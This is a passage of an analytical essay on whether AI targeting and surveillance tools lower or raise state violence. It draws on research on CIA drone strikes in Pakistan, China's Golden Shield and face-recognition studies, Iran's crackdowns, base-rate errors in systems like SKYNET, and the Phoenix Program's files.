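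David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, supports such tools, but his reasons show why they may not reduce deaths. He recalled that in 2015 it could take more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would die. Software that provided this assurance in minutes would satisfy those rules, but it would also remove a delay that had limited the number of strikes.

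### Did better-informed states kill fewer people?

Dictatorships from before AI offer a test of the idea, because some built large networks of informers and others did not. Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, compared the internal security forces of Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea during the Cold War, using archives and interviews with more than 140 people. She argues that dictators have to choose which danger to prepare for. Those who fear a coup split the security forces into rival agencies and staff them from a narrow, trusted group, while those who fear a popular uprising build a single agency with informers throughout society.

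Chiang Kai-shek unified Taiwan's divided security forces in the early 1950s. They had killed thousands in the first years of what became known as the White Terror, but they executed almost nobody in the last two decades of authoritarian rule. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos divided his security forces, and violence rose steadily. Violence in South Korea rose and fell. The United States pressed all three governments to reduce abuses, so American pressure alone cannot explain the difference. Greitens writes that in the better-informed dictatorships, "intelligence becomes a substitute for violence".

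Taiwan's reform is the strongest historical support for the hopeful view, but software might not have the same effect. On Greitens's account, divided agencies are more violent because they know less about the public and have stronger incentives to use force. Taiwan's reform changed both conditions, and software would change only the first. If Marcos had given his rival agencies better lists of opponents, they might well have used them to arrest and kill more people. The reform that reduced killing in Taiwan also left its citizens with less privacy.

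In *State of Repression*, the political scientist Lisa Blaydes compared groups within Saddam Hussein's Iraq, using files captured from Ba'th Party headquarters after the 2003 invasion. According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Lisa Blaydes, State Of Repression, Iraq Under Saddam Hussein* (2025), groups that the state could easily penetrate met more nuanced repression, while those it could not penetrate suffered collective punishment. Differences between dictators cannot explain this pattern, because Saddam ruled throughout. But he may have distrusted some groups from the start, which could explain both why he failed to recruit informers among them and why he wanted to hurt them. Blaydes also argues that collective punishment deepened the divisions between groups, which presumably made informers even harder to find.

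After a failed coup attempt in 1965, Indonesia's army set out to destroy the Communist Party, and soldiers and civilian militias killed hundreds of thousands of people. Mark Winward's *Security Entrenchment and the Dynamics of Politicide* compares three provinces, allowing for the number of potential victims in each. Where the security forces had shallow local roots, they killed more people overall and more for each person they detained, because they could not be selective. Feeding and guarding prisoners also strained these forces, giving them a reason for mass executions. Local civilians who hated the communists could push weak security forces into more killing, or kill people themselves.

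So the better-informed provinces saw fewer deaths, even in a campaign to wipe out a political movement. But the army's aims were the same everywhere, and where it killed less it relied relatively more on detention. Winward's point about prisoners also suggests that a government able to identify suspects much faster than it can house them would face the same pressure that led to executions in Indonesia.

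All three studies measure what states learned through people. A broader test is military strength, which usually brings better intelligence as well as more firepower. *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* (Chae, 2025) examined conflicts between 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011. Stronger militaries were less likely to kill civilians deliberately in democracies and more likely to do so in autocracies. They were also more likely to kill members of ethnic groups excluded from power, whatever the type of government. In 2009, Sri Lanka spent about $151,000 per soldier, compared with about $2,000 in Somalia, yet its forces killed or wounded 430 Tamil civilians in two days of shelling near a supposed safe zone. Chae argues that governments that lose little politically by killing civilians use stronger armies to kill more of them.

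Military capacity is a poor proxy for information because it also includes artillery. But Chae's result fits a narrower version of the hopeful view, in which better tools reduce killing where the ruler already has reasons to avoid it.

### Counting the dead in Pakistan

Supporters of drones could also cite casualty counts. Matthew Fricker, Avery Plaw and B. G. Williams built a database of CIA strikes in Pakistan from Pakistani and Western newspapers. *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign* (2010), their article in Terrorism Monitor, counts 144 strikes up to June 2010 and 1,372 deaths: 1,098 suspected militants, 68 civilians and 206 people they could not classify. That is about 16 suspected militants for every civilian, though the article gives 16.5 in its text and 19.2 in a note. If every unclassified person was a civilian, the ratio drops to 4 to 1. The article puts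 the ratio for Israel's targeted killings in the West Bank and Gaza at about 1.5 to 1. Walsh reports that a later count by Plaw and Fricker, covering strikes through 2011, found a ratio of 19 to 1, or 26 to 1 from Pakistani media alone.

These ratios depend heavily on who counts as a militant. The database counted women and children under 13 as civilians, but counted a man or a teenage boy as a militant if the newspapers called him one. Reporters could rarely enter the tribal areas and often took that label from unnamed officials. As Lawfare observed of a similar tally, the quality of such a count depends on the quality of the reporting it uses. Some of the database's rules instead lowered the militant count, such as taking the lowest figure when reports of militant deaths differed. The journalist Peter Bergen and his colleague Katherine Tiedemann, using different rules, estimated 615 militants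 and 292 civilians, or about 2 to 1. The figures make it fairly likely that civilians were a smaller share of those killed by drones than of those killed in the Pakistani army's ground offensives, but they don't settle how small that share was.

### Why a lower price can mean more violence

People usually use more of something when it gets cheaper. CIA strikes in Pakistan became far more common while also becoming more selective. The agency carried out a single strike in 2004. By 2008 the annual total had reached 33, and the next year it rose to 54. Another 30 strikes followed between January and March 2010. Over the same years, Terrorism Monitor reported, the agency widened its targets to include low-level members of the Pakistani Taliban, and the ratio of militants to civilians killed improved unevenly, from about 6 to 1 in 2004 to 14 to 1 in 2008. Only 50 of the 1,372 people killed were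 leaders.

Walsh suggests this is because drones put no pilots at risk, Americans are more willing to support attacks that endanger no American troops, and covert strikes get less scrutiny from Congress, courts and the press. Drones lowered both the financial cost of strikes and the political risks that governments also weigh.

The share of violence that is selective, the number of people harmed, and the number living under threat of being killed or arrested can therefore move in different directions. The table below uses invented figures for a province over a year. As in the earlier example, 15 of every 16 people killed by shelling are uninvolved, and so are half of those killed in raids. The people under threat are the residents of villages the army shells plus everyone on its lists of suspects.

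| | Before | Raids replace shelling | Raids multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed by shelling | 160 | 32 | 80 |
| Killed in raids | 40 | 68 | 320 |
| Selective share of deaths | 20% | 68% | 80% |
| Total killed | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Uninvolved people killed | 170 | 64 | 235 |
| People under threat | 22,000 | 7,000 | 70,000 |

Cheaper identification leads the army to shell less in both of the later scenarios. In the scenario where raids multiply, the army also targets people it used to ignore, such as couriers, cousins and men who phoned the wrong number, and its list of suspects grows from 2,000 to 60,000. Twice as many people die as before, and the number of uninvolved dead rises from 170 to 235, even though the uninvolved share of victims falls from 85% to 59%. Judged by the selective share alone, this is the best of the three outcomes.

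Supporters can answer that a rise in killing should be brief, because the number of rebels is limited and the army will have nobody left to raid once it has found them or frightened the rest into giving up. In Kikuta and colleagues' model, deaths do rise before they vanish. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the list of enemies is fixed. According to a Washington Post investigation cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Israeli army worked through a list of Hamas targets in Gaza that it had compiled over years, then used AI tools to generate more to keep up the pace of strikes. Israel says that human analysts make the final decisions and that these comply with the law.

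Whether civilian harm rises or falls depends on how fast the number of strikes grows compared with how fast each strike gets safer. Lewis and Ilachinski track both the number of civilians harmed and the rate, meaning the proportion of strikes that harm any. If one strike in ten harms civilians, 100 strikes lead to ten such incidents. If software cuts the rate to one in fifty, 500 strikes lead to the same number. If Maven made ten times as many strikes possible on the first day of the Iran war, as CSIS estimated, the rate would have had to fall by nine-tenths to keep civilian harm the same, unless the army would have made the extra strikes anyway over the following weeks.

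## The view that AI will make repression cheaper and harder to resist

Like armies, governments at peace have reason to identify more people as doing so gets cheaper, and they can benefit without killing anyone. On this pessimistic view, cheaper identification will mainly help rulers find the few people able to organise an opposition and stop them early. The result might be far fewer deaths than in a civil war but far more people living under a government they cannot remove.

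The argument depends on the difference between preventive and reactive repression. Preventive repression aims to stop opposition from organising. The police read messages, keep blacklists, block websites and arrest organisers before anyone marches. Reactive repression starts once people are already protesting, and it includes the worst violence, such as soldiers firing into a crowd. Software that identifies people should cut the cost of prevention by much more, because prevention relies mostly on information while reaction relies mostly on force.

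### Why cheap information may favour rulers

Kalyvas noted that most people living under a dictator have no rival armed group to turn to. The police can therefore harass many of the wrong people without driving them into a rebel army. Governments also hold most of the raw data, since they issue identity cards, register SIM cards and can order phone companies to hand over records.

Before AI, dictators had to choose between reading little of what people wrote and employing a huge secret police. As an invented example, suppose 10 million adults each send 20 messages a day and a clerk can read 2,000 a day. The government would need 100,000 clerks to read everything. A language model could sort the same messages and pass a few hundred to the police.

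Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, adds a financial motive. A dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from people who only grumble has to keep the whole population fairly content with welfare, schools and clinics. Determined opponents are expensive to win over, but they can't do much without the grumblers. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them costs less than funding services for everyone. Digital surveillance also reduces the need for secret police, who may one day threaten the dictator.

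People may also see little reason to resist digital control because, as Guo and Kostka write in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, governments largely conceal it from the public and propaganda makes it seem normal.

### Dragu and Lupu's model

One objection is that technology also helps the opposition. Protesters used social media to organise during the Arab Spring of 2011, for example. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a game-theoretic model to work out whether technology helps governments or their opponents more.

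An authoritarian government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression. An opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. They choose at the same time, because neither can see the other's preparations clearly. The government stops the group from forming with probability S(r). If it fails, the group brings the government down with probability G(p). The government therefore falls with probability

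(1 − S(r)) × G(p).

The government wants to keep power, the opposition wants to end its rule, and each bears the cost of its own effort. Better technology, t, lowers the cost of extra effort for both.

The government represses more when it expects the opposition to work harder, because the threat is bigger, but the opposition works less when it expects more repression, because its effort is more likely to fail. Better technology therefore gives the government reason to repress more, both because repression takes fewer resources and because it expects a more active opposition. In the model, preventive repression always rises with technology, and so does the chance that the government stops the group early. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, because organising also takes fewer resources but the opposition expects more repression.

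Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. The government's best choice is then r = tp, and the opposition's is p = t(1 − r). Solving these together gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²). These formulas give the following figures.

| Technology (t) | Chance the government stops the group early | Chance a group that survives wins | Chance the government falls |
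|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Early improvements in technology put the government in more danger, and later ones make it safer. Predictions that the internet would topple dictators and predictions that it would protect them could therefore both have been right, about different periods.

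Face recognition may be worse for the opposition than this table implies. Dragu and Lupu cite it as a tool that helps governments and does little for activists. When a technology helps only the government, each improvement makes the government less likely to fall. Even a tool that helps only the opposition leads to more preventive repression, because the government reacts to the greater threat. A government would block such a tool if it could.

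These results depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, repression never angers anybody, and more of it always stops more groups. A government whose software mostly flags the wrong people would stop far fewer groups with the same effort. The model also assumes that a single group must organise before anyone can challenge the government, but crowds sometimes gather without an organising group.

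### Why fewer massacres could be a bad sign

If technology in the table rises from 1 to 2, the chance that an opposition group survives long enough to organize street protests falls from 50% to 20%. A government that is as willing to shoot protesters as before will then have 60% fewer occasions to do so, even though its officers are no more humane and its courts are no more effective.

Dragu and Lupu suggest in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* that this may partly explain why killings and torture by governments have declined worldwide. They point to China, which has had no recent massacre of protesters on the scale of Tiananmen Square. Most protests there involve a few dozen or a few hundred people with complaints against local officials. Taiwan's history fits this view as well as the hopeful one. Executions nearly stopped after Chiang Kai-shek unified the security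 services, perhaps in part because so few people dared to organise.

Their other example is Egypt, where President Sisi's government built up the online surveillance that Mubarak's had lacked, and no movement like that of 2011 has appeared since. But Egyptian forces also killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013, and the memory of those killings could explain this just as well. Death counts alone don't show whether a government has given up violence or no longer needs it.

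### Arrests under China's Golden Shield

The best evidence on arrests comes from China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached some counties before others. Its first phase, which the earliest places completed in 2005, linked population records to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. It also included a list of people the police considered a threat to stability. Some of them were petitioners, people who travel to higher authorities to complain. An official in Sichuan told Xu that when a petitioner on the list booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

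Xu compared changes in spending and arrests in counties with and without the system, so that lasting differences between the counties cancelled out. After the first phase, counties with the system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, depending on the method. These figures exclude most of the cost of the system itself, which the central government paid.

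The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu matched these counties with 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a US congressional commission's database, which draws on lists kept by human rights groups. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than the rest. The average for all counties was 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. The increase remains when Xu leaves out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

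The increase is only about 60 extra recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The database must miss many cases, but the result suggests that the police were removing a small number of people, as the theory predicts. By 2017 the difference between the two groups of counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras. If they learned to hide, surveillance may be easier to resist than the pessimists think, unless hiding also meant giving up political activity.

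Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the surveillance system. The shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so a shift of money to security can account for only part of it. This supports Xu's claim that surveillance reduces a ruler's need to keep people content. But most of these systems consisted of databases and cameras, and they began using AI late.

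### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied face recognition by combining 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Police bought more face recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. One contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang required a system covering at least 30 million people.

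It is hard to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest regardless of what the police have bought. They tested whether weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect where police already had more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in face recognition cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When police had bought cameras along with the software, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

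Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the software, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. Companies that won police contracts after unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression in one country can therefore help fund tools that other governments buy.

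The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. In the simplest version of the analysis, it is statistically significant at the 10% level but narrowly misses the more common 5% level. About three-quarters of the recorded events were public demands or threats, such as calls for a policy change, and only a quarter were protests, so the study is better evidence about everyday discontent than about uprisings. Any effect on the wider public may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people in China obey more when they know they are being watched, but that the effect weakens as they get used to surveillance and reassess the risk.

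### What police elsewhere have done

Outside mainland China, it is easier to find out which surveillance tools the police have bought than whom they have arrested with them. Hong Kong's government told legislators in 2025 that it planned to have 60,000 police cameras by 2028, up from about 4,000, and officials expect to use face recognition with them. The city has jailed many opposition politicians, so it is reasonable to fear that the police will use the cameras against dissidents, but the plan is not evidence that they have used them to arrest any.

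India offers a clearer case of police using the technology on individuals. The home minister told parliament in March 2020 that face recognition had identified more than 1,100 people in connection with that year's riots in Delhi. Police used it reactively, on footage from after the violence began, and a match shows only that the software rated two faces as similar.

Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) covers face recognition at protests and in Brazil, Britain, Israel and the Palestinian territories. It also covers tools for extracting data from the phones of activists, journalists and migrants, and spyware in countries that include Egypt, El Salvador, Mexico, Poland, Greece and the United States. Many of these countries hold competitive elections, so the worry extends beyond dictatorships. Cases like these can show that a government spied on a particular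 journalist or activist, but not how many arrests the tools caused, because the police might have found the same people anyway. Xu's comparison between counties comes closer to measuring that effect.

### Iran from 2022 to 2026

Iran is a difficult case for the pessimistic view. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over the hijab rules. The crackdown on the protests that followed left hundreds dead, according to the AFP report *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026). The government then relied more on technology to enforce the dress code. Police used cameras to look for unveiled women, and an app called Nazer let approved citizens report a car carrying one. The car's owner then received a warning by text message. A UN fact-finding mission condemned the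 state's "online, app-based repression", according to UN News' *Iran protests* (2025).

Israel's airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 led to more repression of this kind. Police announced 21,000 arrests, and the authorities cut off the SIM cards of journalists and activists who had criticised the government, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Cutting off SIM cards let the state punish chosen critics without jailing them. They lost access to banking and other essential services without a charge or court order. To get their cards back, they had to delete posts, publish support for the government or close their accounts.

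None of this prevented an uprising in Iran, where protests began on 28 December 2025 after the currency collapsed, as UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026) reported. The protests spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January the government shut down the internet and phone networks. Millions took to the streets. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses told the UN mission they saw them fire on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns.

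The exact death toll is unknown. On 21 January an Iranian state foundation put it at 3,117, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called rioters. A human rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible estimated more than 7,000, including up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces. Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on Iran, said some civil society estimates run into the tens of thousands and that nobody could verify these or the official figure, according to Iran International's *UN probe says Iran protest deaths likely far higher than official figures* (2026). The UN mission called the crackdown the deadliest on protesters since the 1979 revolution, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026). In September 2026 the mission concluded that the killings had taken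 place "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

Dragu and Lupu's model implies that mass challenges to authoritarian governments should become rarer as technology improves. Iran had two nationwide uprisings in just over three years while its government was adding surveillance tools, and far more people died in the second.

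Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that such tools work only before a crowd forms. When 300 people protest, the police can identify and arrest every one of them. If two million people marched in Iran in January, the human rights organisation's estimate of more than 50,000 arrests by mid-February would mean that each marcher faced a risk of about 2.5%, even if everyone arrested had marched. The threat of individual punishment deters people much less in a crowd of that size. An internet shutdown also deprives the state of much of the data it uses to choose whom to target, and research on Syria's civil war has linked internet access to more selective killing by the government.

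Arresting organisers may also do little to prevent unrest when a currency collapses, because people don't need organisers to tell them their savings have gone. Surveillance could even make such unrest worse. If Xu is right that it lets rulers spend less on keeping people content, rulers may have less public goodwill in a crisis. Frightened people also hide their opinions, so a ruler may not see the danger. Dragu and Lupu recall that the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet called a referendum on his rule in 1988, confident of winning, and lost.

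The reply is plausible, but its supporters can use it to explain almost any outcome. They can credit the tools if a country is quiet, and say the tools were never meant for crowds if millions march. The best test is whether uprisings become less frequent as surveillance spreads. China's record fits that prediction and Iran's does not, though Iran's surveillance may be less advanced.

Once the streets had emptied, the government could go back to pursuing individuals. Iran's judiciary said on 17 February that 10,538 people had been referred to it for prosecution. It is unclear how many of them the police identified using cameras or phone data. The government had survived January because enough of its soldiers and police were willing to fire.

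## The view that AI will pick out the wrong people on a large scale

The hopeful and pessimistic views both assume that software can tell rebels and dissidents from everyone else. Sceptics doubt this, and expect that a system searching a whole population for a few enemies will flag mostly people who have done nothing, so that armies and police who trust it will harm many innocent people. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that suspicion based on associations and patterns of behaviour also leads armies to treat more people and buildings as legitimate targets.

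### Where to set the threshold

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make this argument about dictatorships. When software scores people, the government has to decide how high a score counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more of its real opponents but also flags more people who pose no threat (false positives), and raising it misses more opponents (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better software can't remove it, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour under surveillance, and officials distort the data.

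They expect governments to swing between tightening control and suddenly loosening it, and their main example is China's health code. During the pandemic, an app gave residents a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. It sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Anger at the restrictions led to protests in several cities in November 2022. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained some protesters.

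Officials also used the codes against people they wanted to keep away. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, although only 446 were in the city, according to Sixth Tone. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reported that the authorities punished five officials, but red codes kept appearing in depositors' apps.

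The Henan case is weaker evidence for the dilemma than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. Officials in Zhengzhou knew whom they wanted to stop and marked them by hand in a health code meant to detect infection, so they did not misjudge a threshold. The case is better evidence that officials will abuse such a system and that the abuse can become a public scandal.

British police have had to weigh wrong matches against lost leads when using facial recognition. They search for suspects' faces in a database of more than 19 million custody photos. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, so they raised the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the change the next month after forces complained that they were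 getting fewer leads, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reported that later tests found false-match rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. A single threshold can therefore make one group more than 100 times as likely as another to be falsely matched. In an ethnic civil war, software with that flaw could concentrate its mistakes on one community, and people there might see little difference between the resulting arrests and collective punishment.

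### Why a good test finds mostly innocent people

The sceptics' strongest argument concerns the base rate, the share of the population that the system is meant to find. In a population of 1,000,000 that includes 1,000 insurgents, software that correctly classifies 99% of insurgents and 99% of everyone else would flag 990 insurgents. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,000 people, which is 9,990. Only about 9% of the people it flagged would be insurgents.

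Anastasopoulos and Lian give a harsher example, in which ten people in a million are real threats. The same software would flag about 10,000 innocent people to catch those ten.

Moving the threshold changes the mixture. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented detection rates for the same population.

| Threshold | Insurgents flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged who are insurgents | How much likelier an insurgent is to be flagged |
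|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 999 | 49,950 | 2% | 20 times |
| Middle | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 99 times |
| High | 700 | 999 | 41% | 700 times |

The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran into this problem when it tried to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from the way their phones moved and made calls. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides dated June 2012, describes the method. Analysts had the phones of seven known couriers. They hid each one in turn among 100,000 other phones, trained the software on the remaining six, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. When set to find half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. Adding phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" cut that rate to 0.008%.

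The NSA's SKYNET software was scanning about 55 million phones, so a false-positive rate of 0.008% would mean wrongly flagging about 4,400 of them. If 200 couriers were using phones in Pakistan, the software would find 100, and about 2% of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers. One of its searches gave the top score to a phone that the NSA thought probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. An NSA slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas to report, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016).

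Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If software kept catching 99% of insurgents but wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other people, 91% of those it flagged would be insurgents. Somebody would still have to set a threshold, but both error rates would be low. The argument that the software will always be inaccurate therefore depends on their other two points, that people adapt and that officials spoil the data.

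### Why the threat may still deter

The base-rate argument also omits that an insurgent in the first example is 99 times likelier to be flagged than a bystander. Deterrence depends on the gap between helpers' risk (D) and everyone else's (N). If the government arrested everyone the software flagged, it would jail ten innocent people for each insurgent, but joining the insurgents would still raise a person's risk of arrest from 1% (N) to 99% (D).

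Few armed actors could strike everyone on the list. Suppose the army can strike only 500 of the 10,980 people on it and chooses them at random. It would kill about 45 insurgents and 455 others. An insurgent's risk would be about 4.5% and a bystander's about 0.05%. The insurgent's risk is still 99 times the bystander's, but the difference is now only about 4.5 percentage points. In the earlier village example, being hit is a loss of 100 and helping the rebels is a gain of 5. The added risk is then an expected loss of about 4.5, slightly less than the gain, so the threat fails to deter. A list accurate enough to deter people when the army can strike everyone on it may not deter them when the army can strike only a twentieth.

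The effect also depends on whether people can see why someone was targeted. In a town of 10,000 with ten insurgents, the software would flag about ten insurgents and 100 other people. The neighbours don't know who the insurgents are, so they can't see that insurgents were 99 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else. They see 110 people disappear, and most of the families are sure their relative had done nothing. If nobody explains the arrests, townspeople may conclude that the list is random and that staying out of the war won't protect them. If soldiers find weapons in some of the houses, or if people believe the army has a good informer, the same list could persuade them that the army knows what it is doing.

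The Algerian villagers Kalyvas describes assumed that anyone the rebels executed must have been a traitor, because the rebels had agents living among them. A score from a distant computer lacks that credibility. The army could publish its evidence, but insurgents would then learn which behaviour to avoid.

The armed actor can also misread the software's accuracy figure. With the invented values used earlier for Kikuta and colleagues' model, an armed actor kills a suspect only if the chance of guilt is above 25%. A commander who knew that the real chance was 9% would let the suspects go, but one who heard that the software was "99% accurate" and took this to mean that 99% of suspects were guilty would kill them.

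### The Phoenix Program's files

The Phoenix Program provides the closest historical record of a large campaign run on files and lists. South Vietnam created it in 1968, with American advisers and money, to coordinate dozens of police and intelligence efforts against the Vietcong's civilian organisers and supporters. Local offices kept blacklists, dossiers and sometimes maps of hamlets with the occupants' names and photographs. Clerks coded some of this information for an IBM mainframe.

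Douglass (2015) analysed the surviving Phoenix database in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*. The database covers July 1970 to December 1972 and records up to 45 facts about each of 73,712 suspects. Government forces killed 15,438 of them and captured 22,215. Another 12,103 defected, and 23,943 were still at large. Douglass concludes that Phoenix was not mainly an assassination programme, contrary to what many of its critics believed.

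About two-thirds of the records were created after the person died, was captured or defected. The others are files on people who were still at large, which Douglass describes as a growing wish list. Only 6.6% of those files, about 1,700, have an update showing that the person later died, was captured or defected. The true share is probably higher, since clerks may have opened a new record instead of updating the old one, though some of the updates may be errors.

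About half of the people who were killed, captured or defected had not been on any list. Of the 24,285 people on the "most wanted" list, 65% were still at large. Only about a third of the killings and captures came from operations aimed at a particular person, and the rest happened during ordinary operations. Low-ranking people made up much of the total. Government forces captured 57% of the women in the database and killed 6%, while they captured 22% of the men and killed 25%. Full members of the communist party were more likely to be dead than captured, but nearly half were still free.

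Informers or agents identified about a third of the people the government got, and captured documents identified about 9%. Nearly a quarter, mostly defectors, identified themselves by confessing. One defector, To Van Xiem, an official in the Vietcong's farmers' association, was on no blacklist when he gave himself up in March 1971. His interrogators wrote a 30-page report that named 52 other people.

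These figures suggest that Phoenix's offices could produce names much more easily than they could find the people. Phones and cameras make people easier to find, so a modern Phoenix might reach many more of those on its lists. Whether that would make the violence more accurate depends on the lists. The database can't show how accurate Phoenix's lists were, because it records whom the government accused and what happened to them, with no independent check of what they had done. Douglass thinks that many of the accused had verifiable links to the rebels, and that the programme posed a credible risk to people thinking of joining, much as policing deters crime through a small chance of punishment.

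The database has also misled experts. Kalyvas and Kocher found that suspects whom officials marked "confirmed", because three sources or one irrefutable source had named them, were much less likely to be killed or captured than unconfirmed suspects, which suggested that the guilty were safer than the innocent. Douglass traced this to a conversion error. When archivists or technicians moved the files to a modern format, blanks became "No", so all 48,074 records made after the event counted as unconfirmed. Software trained on that file would have learned the same false pattern.

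### Bad labels and quotas

More computing power won't fix scoring software trained on people wrongly labelled as enemy members. Israel's Lavender system learned from data on known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members that also included some Palestinian civil defence workers, according to intelligence sources whose account Fortune (2024) summarised. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100. Such a system might well give a rescue worker a high score, and Lavender's reported 10% error rate would not include this kind of mistake if the reviewers relied on the same labels.

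Security forces sometimes deliberately label the wrong people as enemies. After Álvaro Uribe became Colombia's president in 2002, his government rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas. Some soldiers murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat, a practice Colombians call "false positives". Using records kept by a Jesuit organisation, Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020) found in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* that these murders rose most in municipalities where courts were weak and where colonels, who needed results to become generals, commanded more of the brigades. Attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not discernibly fall in the places with more colonels.

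Colombia's peace tribunal now counts 7,837 victims of "false positive" killings between 1990 and 2016, up from an earlier official figure of 6,402, according to The Bogotá Post's *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*. The tribunal first sentenced former soldiers for these crimes in September 2025, when it ordered 12 of them to do eight years of reparations work for their role in 135 killings, according to Reuters' *Colombia court sentences 12 ex-soldiers to reparations work for executions* (2025).

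These murders required no software, and AI could make similar ones easier or harder to hide. An officer might cite a victim's high score as proof of guilt, but phone records might prove that the victim was nowhere near a battle, if a court could get them. Until somebody corrected the files, each murdered farmer would also be labelled a guerrilla in the AI's training data.

Soldiers in Vietnam had similar incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues cite histories of the war in which officers set quotas for enemy dead and needed a high body count for promotion. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, dictators' officials have such incentives too, and they suppress alerts when the leadership demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance. In *The alibi of AI*, Downey (2025) argues that people who adjust the thresholds in targeting systems seem to widen the pool of targets more often than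 they question it.

### Hiding from the system

People change what they do when they know someone is watching them. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Russia tried face paint. In China, people use coded language and move from public posts to private chats. The demonstrators of November 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such changes make a model's training data outdated, so the software keeps looking for behaviour its targets have dropped.

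When al-Qaeda's fighters fled Timbuktu in Mali in 2013, they left behind a list of 22 tips for avoiding drones, according to *Al-Qaida tipsheet on avoiding drones found in Mali* (Callimachi 2013). A commander in Yemen had written it two years earlier. It advised fighters to camouflage their cars, hide under trees and use dolls to stage fake gatherings. The fighters in Mali bought grass mats at $1.40 each to stretch over their vehicles, smeared them with mud and sugar, and parked under mango trees. A retired US Air Force colonel who had helped to set up the Predator drone programme said that even an infrared sensor would have trouble finding a car left overnight under a mat.

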